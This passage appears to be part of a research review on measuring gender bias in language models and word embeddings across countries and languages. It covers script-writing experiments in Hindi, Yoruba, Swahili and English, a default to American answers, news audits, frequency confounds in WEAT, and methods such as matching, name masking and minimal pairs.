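|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | 1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | 1.27 |
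| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | 0.64 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | 0.39 |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | 0.44 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | 0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | 0.30 |
| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | 0.23 |

The shifts for India, Kenya and Nigeria in English were not statistically significant, and neither was the one in Hausa. Testing the models only in English would therefore have missed most of the effect.

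The English scripts have exactly the same share of men, 51.3%, for all four nationalities. With 5,500 scripts per nationality, chance alone should produce slightly different figures. Kazemi and colleagues may have combined all the English scripts before comparing them with each country's direct answers. If so, the table can't show whether naming a nationality in English changes the characters' gender, though the contrast between English and the local languages would remain.

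Grammar may explain part of that contrast. The Hindi request in the paper uses *vyakti*, a grammatically masculine word for "person", with a matching masculine verb form. This could make a model more likely to treat the character as a man.

Yoruba and Swahili each use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so GPT-4o-mini had to rely on names and other clues, and may have chosen "man" when these were unclear. Two people checked 160 scripts, and the program matched them in 69 of the 71 cases where both saw a definite gender. But the checkers read English translations, in which a neutral pronoun may already have become "he". Speakers of Yoruba and Swahili would have to check the original scripts to rule this out.

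Hausa distinguishes "he" from "she", and it showed no clear shift. However, the Hausa request printed in the paper asks for several Nigerians who work as doctors rather than one. A script about a group scores 0, which could hide a shift toward men. Leaving out such scripts barely changed the result for all languages combined, but the effect on Hausa alone could be larger.

### Models adapted to one country

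The three local models shifted differently. N-ATLaS, made for Nigeria, shifted 0.75 toward men, about as much as the average model. Sarvam-M, made for India, shifted by only 0.26, too little to distinguish from chance. UlizaLlama3, made for Kenya, was the only one to shift toward women, by 0.26, with borderline significance.

UlizaLlama3's developers had trained it further on conversations in which most participants were pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS started from the same family of models, so Kazemi and colleagues think these conversations probably caused the difference. That is plausible, but the two models also wrote in different languages. Even if the conversations did cause the difference, they may have changed whom the model writes about without making its portrayal of gender roles more Kenyan.

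Models developed locally don't necessarily match local people in other tests either. The emotionality comparison in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* also covers three models made for East Asia. In Japanese, Syn-Pro's gap between women and men was 0.54 standard deviations, close to the 0.47 among people in Japan. In Korean, HyperCLOVA X had a gap of 0.16, compared with 0.41 among Koreans. In Chinese, DeepSeek had a gap of 0.11, compared with 0.65 among people in Hong Kong. Even Syn-Pro's match was partly luck, because it exaggerated the gap in sentimentality and understated the gaps in fearfulness and anxiety, and these errors largely cancelled out.

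### What corrective instructions did

Kazemi and colleagues also added one of three instructions to the writing requests: to include balanced representation across genders, not to default to a male protagonist, or to match who performs the role in the country. The first two made the characters mostly women in every model except UlizaLlama3. GPT-5.1's correlation with the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. The third avoided the excess of women but did not reliably improve any model's results.

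The correlation could have fallen even if the first instruction worked, because scripts in which exactly half the characters in every role were women would have no correlation with any survey. A correlation below zero is a clearer sign of overcorrection, because it means roles people associate with men tended to get more women than roles they associate with women. The experiment had no neutral instruction for comparison, so some of the change could come from adding any extra sentence.

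Developers would also have to decide whether scripts should match the survey or be balanced. Scripts that match the survey repeat the current division of roles, including parts that people in the country may want to change. If developers balance the roles instead, they are choosing how women and men should appear in another country's media.

### Do the scripts copy films and television?

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the media in their training text. Their main evidence is the share of men in the scripts. At 66%, it is closer than the share in the direct answers to the 75% that a review reports for film and television. But men are also about three quarters of the people in the news, so the 66% fits news just as well. The researchers didn't examine any training text.

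The averages also cover different roles. The film and television figure counts characters in any role, while the scripts cover 22 fixed roles, ten of them household activities. Comparing individual roles is fairer, and this is possible for three of them. All figures below are percentages of men.

| Role | Direct answers | Scripts | US prime-time television | Films from several countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
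| Medical doctor | 70% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Legislator or senior official | 86% | 67% | 72% | 91% |
| University teacher | 54% | 61% | no figure | 94% |

In the models' scripts, doctors and legislators were less male than in the direct answers, whereas copying film would have made them more male. Only university teachers moved toward the film figure, and they remained far from it. This comparison is less certain because unclear cases pull the script figures toward 50%. Still, these three roles give little support to the idea that the models copy film.

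A model may make characters male by default. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) analyses 23,800 stories about animals, whose gender can't be explained by who holds which jobs. About 34% of the stories used masculine language for the animal and less than 9% used feminine language. Another 38% used neutral words such as "it", and 19% avoided gender altogether. The models may well have learned this default from human stories, but it isn't specific to any role or country.

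Other comparisons of human and machine writing have had mixed results. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compared stories that GPT-3.5 and Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. Both sets of stories associated female protagonists more with appearance and less with intellect than male ones. This fits the idea that models imitate human writing, although the shared prompts could have encouraged similar characters.

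Nah, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias or Algorithmic Reconstruction?*, came closer to a direct test because they knew part of the training text. They further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on American television news transcripts about abortion and immigration. In the abortion stories, the machine-written CNN transcripts had a higher ratio of female to male words than the real ones, while the machine-written Fox News transcripts had a lower ratio. Pronouns in the real transcripts mostly referred to politicians such as Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, but in the machine-written ones they more often referred to "a person" or "a woman". The gender balance changed because the model kept to the topic without reproducing the mix of people. The transcripts weren't GPT-2's only source, since it had already been trained on millions of web pages.

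### The default to American answers

Kazemi and colleagues named a nationality in every request. Ordinary users often don't, so the model has to infer which country they mean. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages with 44 questions, such as what the emergency phone number is or when the constitution was signed. The language of the question was the only clue to the country.

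Their measure of American bias is the share of responses that include the American answer, minus the share expected if models gave only local answers. They subtract the expected share because some local answers are the same as the American one. A model that answers in Indonesian that the drinking age is 21, for instance, is right about both Indonesia and the United States. In the 11 languages other than English, 26% of the correct local answers were also the American answer, but 50% of the models' responses included the American answer, so the bias is 0.24.

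In 17.5% of responses, the models gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about the constitution with the 1787 signing of the U.S. Constitution. In another 8.7%, the question had several correct answers in that language, and the model chose one that also applied to the United States.

Training on instructions increased the bias because it led models to list more answers per question, and they often added the American one. Models also favoured some countries over others that share the same language. In Spanish, they gave answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina more often than expected and those for Bolivia and Honduras less often, so a Spanish prompt may not produce text suited to a particular Latin American country.

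None of the 44 questions is about what women and men do. The closest are about parental leave and the retirement age. The bias was 0.30 for questions about the state and country and 0.07 for questions about leisure and culture, so it may be weaker for social customs. However, the leisure and culture group has three questions. Gender roles are also unlike facts such as phone numbers, because countries can share a stereotype and differ only in its strength.

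The test shows that a model can bring American facts into another language, so it plausibly does the same with gender associations. But this would not easily explain the Hindi scripts about Indians, which were 84% male. The English scripts about Americans were about half male, so a model that applied its English-language pattern to India would have written fewer men.

### Audits of model-written news

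Models already write some of the news. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), AI use is more frequent in articles in languages other than English. If models include more men in articles in some of those languages, as Kazemi and colleagues found for scripts, an audit of only English articles could miss this pattern.

In *Bias of AI-generated content*, Fang, Che and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the headlines of 8,629 articles from The New York Times and Reuters and had them write the articles. They then calculated what share of the gendered words in each article were female. This share was lower in the model's version than in the original in 56% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. The figure for ChatGPT was 57%.

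These figures overstate how often models reduce the share of female words, because they include only originals that contain such words. Suppose that female words make up 60% of the gendered words in one original and 0% in another, and that a model's versions both have 30%. The average stays at 30%, but only the first article counts, so the share appears to fall in 100% of cases. This selection could fully account for a result of 57%, though 74% is harder to explain this way. When Fang and colleagues compared topics instead of words, the model's version had a smaller share of topics related to women in only 26% to 41% of cases.

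A model also has less freedom to choose a person's gender in news than in fiction, because a headline about a named minister usually settles it, whereas a request for a film about a secretary leaves it open. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) found that when models summarised English articles, gender had little effect on which content they selected, but there were signs of bias in the details they invented. The male shift in Kazemi and colleagues' scripts may therefore be smaller in news reports based on supplied facts, and larger where a model makes up an eyewitness or a typical worker.

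Later audits of model-written news have mostly measured political slant. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, compared 2,100 human articles with 56,700 generated ones, and Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 generated articles. One small study of gender, the master's thesis *A Feminist Analysis of Gender Bias* (2025), compares Euronews articles about the 2022 men's World Cup with AI versions and reports gender bias in both. *ChatGPT as journalistic gatekeeper* (2026) compares news summaries for Bangladesh and the United States, but it examines sources and geographic bias rather than gender.

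A search found no audit from 2025 or 2026 that both measures gender in model-written news and varies the country. Researchers could start with the articles from *Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines* (2024), which had models write news from headlines in English, Turkish, Hungarian and Persian to help train programs that detect machine-written text. Turkish, Hungarian and Persian use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so an audit of the articles in those languages would face the same difficulty as an audit of the Yoruba and Swahili scripts.

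## Telling writing style apart from social bias

A gap between two countries' gender scores is easier to find than to explain. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) gave six language models posts from Reddit communities linked to four countries and scored the models' choices between women and men. The average gender score was 0.200 for Canada, 0.294 for Australia, 0.301 for Spain and 0.319 for Mexico. These scores don't show that Mexican posts bring out the most stereotyping and Canadian posts the least.

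### What the Reddit scores measure

Sun used 500 posts about gender per country, from communities such as r/toronto and r/sydney. Three people living in the country had to agree that a post contained a gender stereotype. Sun then blanked out the words that reveal gender and offered the model two ways to fill the gaps, one that fitted the stereotype and one that went against it. For a Spanish sentence about someone who works at a technology company, the choices were *él* (he) with *ingeniero* and *ella* (she) with *ingeniera*. Both are grammatical, so the grammar doesn't give away an answer. Each model answered ten times per post, and the score for the post is

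$$B = \frac{2\,|X - 5|}{10}$$

where $X$ is the number of answers that fit the stereotype. A five–five split scores 0. Ten stereotyped answers score 1, but so do ten answers that go against the stereotype, because the vertical bars remove the minus sign. The score therefore measures how one-sided the answers are. Mexico's higher figure could even mean that the models contradicted Mexican stereotypes more consistently.

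Removing the sign has a second effect, which is that random answers don't average out to zero. If a model tossed a coin for each answer, it would get the following scores:

| Split of ten answers | Score | How often a coin produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 24.6% |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 41.0% |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 23.4% |
| 8–2 | 0.6 | 8.8% |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| 10–0 | 1 | 0.2% |

Flipping a coin would give an average score of 0.246, higher than Canada's 0.200. The three commercial models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all more than two years old) scored below 0.246 for every country, except that Gemini scored 0.248 for Mexico. A score below 0.246 doesn't prove that a model is fair. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 if each option came first five times. A model that gave the same answer all ten times on a fifth of the posts and split five–five on the rest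 would average 0.200.

The posts also differ between countries. If people in the Australian communities wrote mostly about nurses and builders, and people in the Canadian communities mostly about neighbours and dentists, the models could give more one-sided answers to the Australian posts regardless of what Australians think about women. Sun points out that topic, community and wording all vary with the country, and that the results don't rank countries by prejudice.

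One such difference may be enough to explain the gap between Mexico and Spain. Sun balanced favourable and unfavourable stereotypes in the English posts, and the unfavourable ones scored higher (0.293 against 0.200). The Spanish posts were not balanced this way. If the two kinds of stereotype differ in score by as much in Spanish, a share of unfavourable stereotypes 19 percentage points higher in the Mexican posts than in those from Spain would produce the whole gap of 0.018.

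Chance could also produce a gap of this size. As a rough estimate, drawing a different 500 posts from each country would typically change the difference between two countries by 0.01 to 0.02. All six models scored higher for Mexico than for Spain, but they all answered the same posts, so their agreement is little evidence against chance. The gap of 0.094 between Australia and Canada is too large to attribute to chance, but differences in the posts' topics could still explain it.

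### Topic, genre and corpus size

In *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) collected news from sources in 22 countries and found that American sources covered the whole world, while Bangladeshi ones wrote mainly about nearby countries such as India and China. A corpus of American news may therefore mention more foreign presidents and generals, most of whom are men. An embedding trained on it could link men with power partly because of who governs other countries.

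Genre can mislead a program too. *Discriminating Similar Languages* (Goutte, Léger and colleagues, 2016) analysed two competitions in which programs had to identify the language or national variety of short newspaper excerpts, for example whether a Spanish text came from Argentina or Spain. When two teams in the first competition trained their programs on additional text from other sources, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% for one team and from 91.8% to 88.0% for the other. Goutte and colleagues suggest this was probably because programs also learn the topics and genres of a particular collection. A model trained on one newspaper's court reports could likewise learn patterns specific to court reports rather than to the country.

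The country labels can also be wrong. The first competition included British and American English, but so many American newspapers had republished British articles that the organisers considered the task unfeasible and dropped it the following year. Republished articles make two countries' journalists seem to write more alike than they do.

Small corpora give unstable scores. Durrheim and colleagues explain that training an embedding involves chance, so two embeddings trained on the same text differ slightly, and that small changes to the text can shift the distances between words. They recommend training several embeddings, each on a random 90% of the corpus, and averaging the results. In the studies they reviewed, scores were usually very stable when tested this way. But the test detects only random error, so it would miss anything that distorts the scores in the same direction every time.

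### Names and word frequency

Word frequency can cause this kind of distortion, and the clearest regional example concerns race. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they used WEAT to measure whether names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were. They compared the scores with people's attitudes and with residential segregation.

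To control for corpus size, the researchers first trained one embedding on an equal number of tweets from each area. For each area, they then continued training from that embedding on 500,000 tweets from that area alone. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores. The table shows how strongly the WEAT scores were related to five measures, first unadjusted, then adjusted for factors such as poverty, education and population, and finally adjusted only for how often Black names occurred compared with white ones.

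| Measure | No adjustment | Usual adjustments | Name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Warmer feelings toward white people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the relations in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Without the last column, the first row would look like solid evidence that tweets reflect local prejudice. The minus signs gave reason to doubt this, though, because they mean that areas whose tweets seemed more hostile had less racial resentment and segregation.

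Van Loon and colleagues attribute the pattern to how embeddings treat rare words. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore tend to end up closer to negative words. Black names are rarer where fewer Black Americans live, so tweets from those areas looked more hostile regardless of what people wrote.

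The adjustment could remove some real prejudice as well, if prejudice affects how often people mention Black names. It also explains segregation less well than the other measures. But a score is not good evidence of what people in a region believe if it loses most of its relation to their attitudes after adjustment for name counts.

Gender scores have a similar weakness, because they can depend on how often a word occurs. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled the roughly 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours, so no real gender associations remained. Word2vec embeddings trained on the shuffled text still placed frequent words closer to male words, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. GloVe, another embedding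 program, did the same and also placed rare words closer to female words.

The probable cause is that male words are themselves more frequent. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and "she" 3.5 million times. If embeddings partly sort words by frequency, common words end up near "he" just because both are common. WEAT compares two lists of words, so some of this distortion cancels out if both lists are equally common, but not if a country's newspapers use career words much more often than family words.

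This matters for comparisons between countries because women appear less often in some countries' text than in others'. In the school textbooks that Crawfurd and colleagues studied, women appeared more often where their legal rights were better. Inequality and word frequency may therefore be correlated, as racial attitudes and name frequency were in the American tweets. Frequency could account for part of Friedman and colleagues' finding that government words in tweets are more closely associated with women in more equal countries. If people there mention women more often, the female words move closer to other common words, which may include government words. Friedman and colleagues' random word sets showed almost no relation with equality, which is some evidence against this explanation, but random words may be less common than "government" or "minister".

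Valentini and colleagues prefer a score based directly on counts. For a word $x$, it is

$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{female words})}{P(x \mid \text{male words})}$$

The numerator is the share of words near female words that are $x$, and the denominator is the same share near male words. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 words near male words, 20 of which are "minister", and 3,000 words near female words, 6 of which are "minister". Both shares are 0.2%, so the score is zero even though "minister" appears near male words more than three times as often.

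In the shuffled text, this score didn't clearly depend on the word's frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It is also unreliable for rare words, and it reflects only words that appear close together, so phrases such as "male nurse" can distort it. A result that holds with both counts and embeddings is more convincing than one that holds with either alone.

### Matching people and events

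Researchers can reduce the effect of topic by comparing texts about similar people. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) did this with 444,045 English Wikipedia biographies of living people. They used a program to match each article about a woman with an article about a man that had similar Wikipedia categories. Rare categories counted for more, since two "American short story writers" have more in common than two "living people". They discarded pairs with fewer than two shared categories, which left 64,828 pairs.

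Before matching, the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club". Wikipedia has more articles about male footballers than about female ones, so these words reflected who has an article, not how editors describe women. After matching, words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced them at the top of the list.

Matching can reverse a result. Articles about Asian Americans were longer on average than other articles about Americans (738 words against 711), but shorter than articles about people with similar careers and backgrounds (792 against 854). Both averages changed because matching excluded people without a close enough counterpart.

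Field and colleagues also describe a problem with comparing languages. If English biographies of women mention family more than Spanish ones do, English editors may stereotype women more, or they may write more about everyone's family. Comparing women with men within each language helps tell these explanations apart. In an invented example, English biographies have 8 family words per thousand for women and 6 for men, and Spanish ones have 5 and 3. The gap between women and men is 2 in both languages, which suggests that the English figure for women is higher because of writing style.

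The comparison also depends on the measure. As a ratio, the Spanish biographies look more stereotyped, because women get 1.67 times as many family words as men in the Spanish text and 1.33 times as many in the English text. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

For newspapers, researchers could match events instead of people, for example by comparing how Peruvian and Mexican journalists reported the same summit. *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications* (2013) describes a system that groups each day's news by event in 19 languages. It links the groups across languages when they share subjects, places, names and similar-looking words.

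Matching leaves some differences uncontrolled, because Wikipedia's categories don't record everything that affects how an editor writes about someone. Field and colleagues also can't always tell whether a remaining difference comes from Wikipedia's editors, from the newspapers those editors rely on or from society. Matched events are an unusual sample, because newspapers in two countries are more likely to both cover a summit or a World Cup final than a local robbery. Both newspapers may also print the same news agency's report. Matching also hides any bias in the choice of whom and what to cover. If one country's newspapers ignore women's football and the other's don't, no matched pair will show the difference.

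### Masking names and places

Another remedy is to replace names with a neutral marker. Names of people, cities and companies can identify a text's country but reveal nothing about attitudes toward women there, and coverage of one famous politician can link "minister" to that politician's gender for years.

Masking names, however, hides little of a country's style. In the second competition that Goutte and colleagues analysed, the organisers prepared one set of newspaper excerpts as printed and another with the names replaced. The best program's accuracy fell only from 95.54% to 94.01%. Butnaru and Ionescu (2019), in *MOROCO*, found a similar drop in Romanian-language news from the five most popular news websites in each of Romania and Moldova. Their best program identified the country of 95.6% of articles with names and 94.1% without them.

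Spelling and word choice distinguished Moldovan news text from Romanian. Moldovan journalists wrote *cînd* (when) and *tenismen* (tennis player), while Romanian journalists wrote *când* and preferred *jucător de tenis*. A model can treat two spellings of a word as different words and learn separate associations for each, even though these differences have nothing to do with beliefs about gender.

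Masking can also remove information that a gender study needs. In "Anna Visser promised subsidies", the name is the only sign that the politician is a woman. Masking can also make sentences ambiguous in other ways. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) tested whether programs classify a text and its simplified version the same way. Masking names made the results more consistent for emotions and fake news but less consistent for topics, probably because of this ambiguity.

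Replacing names with similar ones loses less information than masking them. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), a speech study, describes making three versions of a sentence: one with each name replaced by a similar one, such as one world capital for another, one with the names masked, and one with only the names. Researchers studying gender could replace each woman's name with that of another woman of similar prominence. A large change in the bias score would mean that the score depends on particular people. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) uses a simpler check, training programs on both masked and unmasked text. Neither approach changes the topics or the phrasing around the names.

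### Comparing groups and attributes together

Models can also prefer a word for reasons unrelated to a stereotype. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 in *The Missing Minimal Pair*. They had the model start with "Boys" or "Girls" and calculated the average log probability per token of two possible endings. An average closer to zero means the ending is more likely.

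| Group | "are good at math" | "are bad at math" |
|---|---|---|
| Boys | −3.15 | −3.26 |
| Girls | −2.82 | −2.78 |
| Boys minus girls | −0.33 | −0.48 |

A test that uses only the first ending would conclude that the model considers girls better at maths. A test that uses only the second would conclude that it considers them worse. The model gives a higher probability to both endings after "Girls", which may have nothing to do with maths. Stepanova and colleagues remove this general preference by subtracting one difference from the other:

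$$-0.33 - (-0.48) = 0.15$$

The positive result means that the model links boys with being good at maths slightly more than it links girls with it.

They tested nine models or model versions on 158 to 194 stereotypes each in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. When tested with one ending at a time, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes produced such a contradiction, depending on the model and language. Sun's test has the same weakness. It compares a male and a female engineer but includes no opposite attribute, so a model that prefers "he" would look one-sided on every post. WEAT avoids the problem because it compares words for two groups of people with two groups of other words.

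Stepanova and colleagues recommend a second score, called mutual information, for comparing languages. It measures how much knowing the group helps to predict the ending, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Based on the figures above, if the model could choose only between the two endings, it would choose "good" 52.7% of the time for boys and 49.0% for girls, which gives a score of about 0.001. Like Sun's score, mutual information ignores the direction of the association, so a strong stereotype and its reverse can get the same result.

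With this score, gender stereotypes showed almost no statistically significant differences between languages, but for stereotypes about people from particular regions, many models had weaker associations in Spanish, Russian and Chinese than in English. Some gaps between languages in earlier studies may therefore come from a general preference for certain words. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the associations are equally strong. A translated set of stereotypes, like the one in EuroGEST, can also miss local ones.

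The joint scores still depend on wording. The researchers had language models write up to 20 paraphrases of each stereotype, such as "Women chatter constantly" for "Women talk a lot". They split the paraphrases in half and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on the score, so a different choice of phrases would change the order of many stereotypes.

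### Four runs instead of two

All these remedies change the text or the score. Researchers also need to know whether a difference comes from the training text or the test text. Suppose they train one model on news from country A and another on news from country B, then test each on both countries' news. The table shows invented figures for bias amplification.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Average |
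|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Models trained on A's news and models trained on B's news have the same average bias score, 0.15. In the cross-country runs, the model trained on A scores 0.20 and the model trained on B scores 0.18, but this gap comes from the test text, since models score 0.02 higher on average when tested on B's news. Testing a model on the other country's news also raises the average score by 0.08, from 0.11 in the two same-country runs to 0.19 in the two cross-country runs.

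If training on A's news produced a stronger association, the model trained on it should score higher than the model trained on B's news when both are tested on either country's news. For example, scores of 0.14 and 0.24 in the first row would average 0.19, compared with an average of 0.15 for the model trained on B's news. Florez reported only the two cross-country combinations of Peruvian and Mexican news, so his figures can't separate these effects.

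Butnaru and Ionescu did all four runs for a different task, sorting Moldovan and Romanian news into six topics such as sport and politics. The figures below are the accuracy of their best program with names masked.

| Trained on | Tested on Moldovan news | Tested on Romanian news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan news | 92.7% | 68.2% | 80.4% |
| Romanian news | 82.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Average | 87.5% | 71.6% | |

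Training on Moldovan news gave scores about 2 points higher on average than training on Romanian news. The two cross-country runs suggest the opposite, since the program scored 68.2% when trained on Moldovan news and tested on Romanian news, and 82.3% the other way round. This 14-point gap arose because the Romanian articles were harder to sort, whichever country's news the program had learned from. The mismatch between countries lowered scores by another 8.6 points. Both countries share a standard written language, so the mismatch could be at least as large between countries whose written languages differ more.

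Four runs can show where a difference comes from, but not what in the text causes it. If training on A's news does produce more bias, the cause could still be the amount of football coverage in that news.

### A study that could settle the question for news

Researchers would have to combine these methods to find out whether a difference between two countries' newspapers is social or stylistic. Peru and Mexico would suit such a study because they share a language, so grammatical gender would have much the same effects in both.

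Each country would need perhaps five newspapers with different politics and readers, because newspapers in the same country can differ as much as the Dutch ones Wevers studied. The researchers would take equal numbers of articles from the same years, remove agency reports and reprints, and then match articles about the same events. They would decide in advance which word lists and scores to use.

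To separate content from style, the researchers would next rewrite every article twice, once in the style of Peruvian newspapers and once in that of Mexican ones, keeping the same facts, people and quotations. A language model would probably do the rewriting and could add gender associations of its own, so they would rewrite each article even in its own country's style, to put all the text through the same process. Human checkers would have to confirm that the rewriting had not changed anyone's gender, such as a minister's, or added people, such as a wife the original didn't mention.

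They would then train five models on each newspaper in each style, each from a different random starting point, and test every model on all the newspapers. With ten newspapers and two styles, that makes 100 models, which is feasible if the models are small.

Suppose models trained on Peruvian content had an average amplification of 0.20 in Peruvian style and 0.14 in Mexican style, and those trained on Mexican content had 0.19 and 0.13. Writing style would then explain nearly all of the difference, because changing the style would change amplification by 0.06 and changing the content would change it by only 0.01. If the figures were instead 0.20 and 0.19 for Peruvian content and 0.14 and 0.13 for Mexican content, the difference would lie in what the journalists reported about women and men. Either conclusion would require the gap between countries to be clearly larger than the usual gap between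 newspapers in the same country.

A second version of the study would use the events each newspaper chose to cover instead of matched events. Comparing the two versions would show how much that choice affects the results. Researchers could then report that effect separately and let readers decide whether to count it as bias.

A difference in content still wouldn't prove that people in the two countries hold different stereotypes. The researchers would also need employment figures to check who does which jobs, and a survey like the one by Cao and colleagues to find out what people in each country believe.
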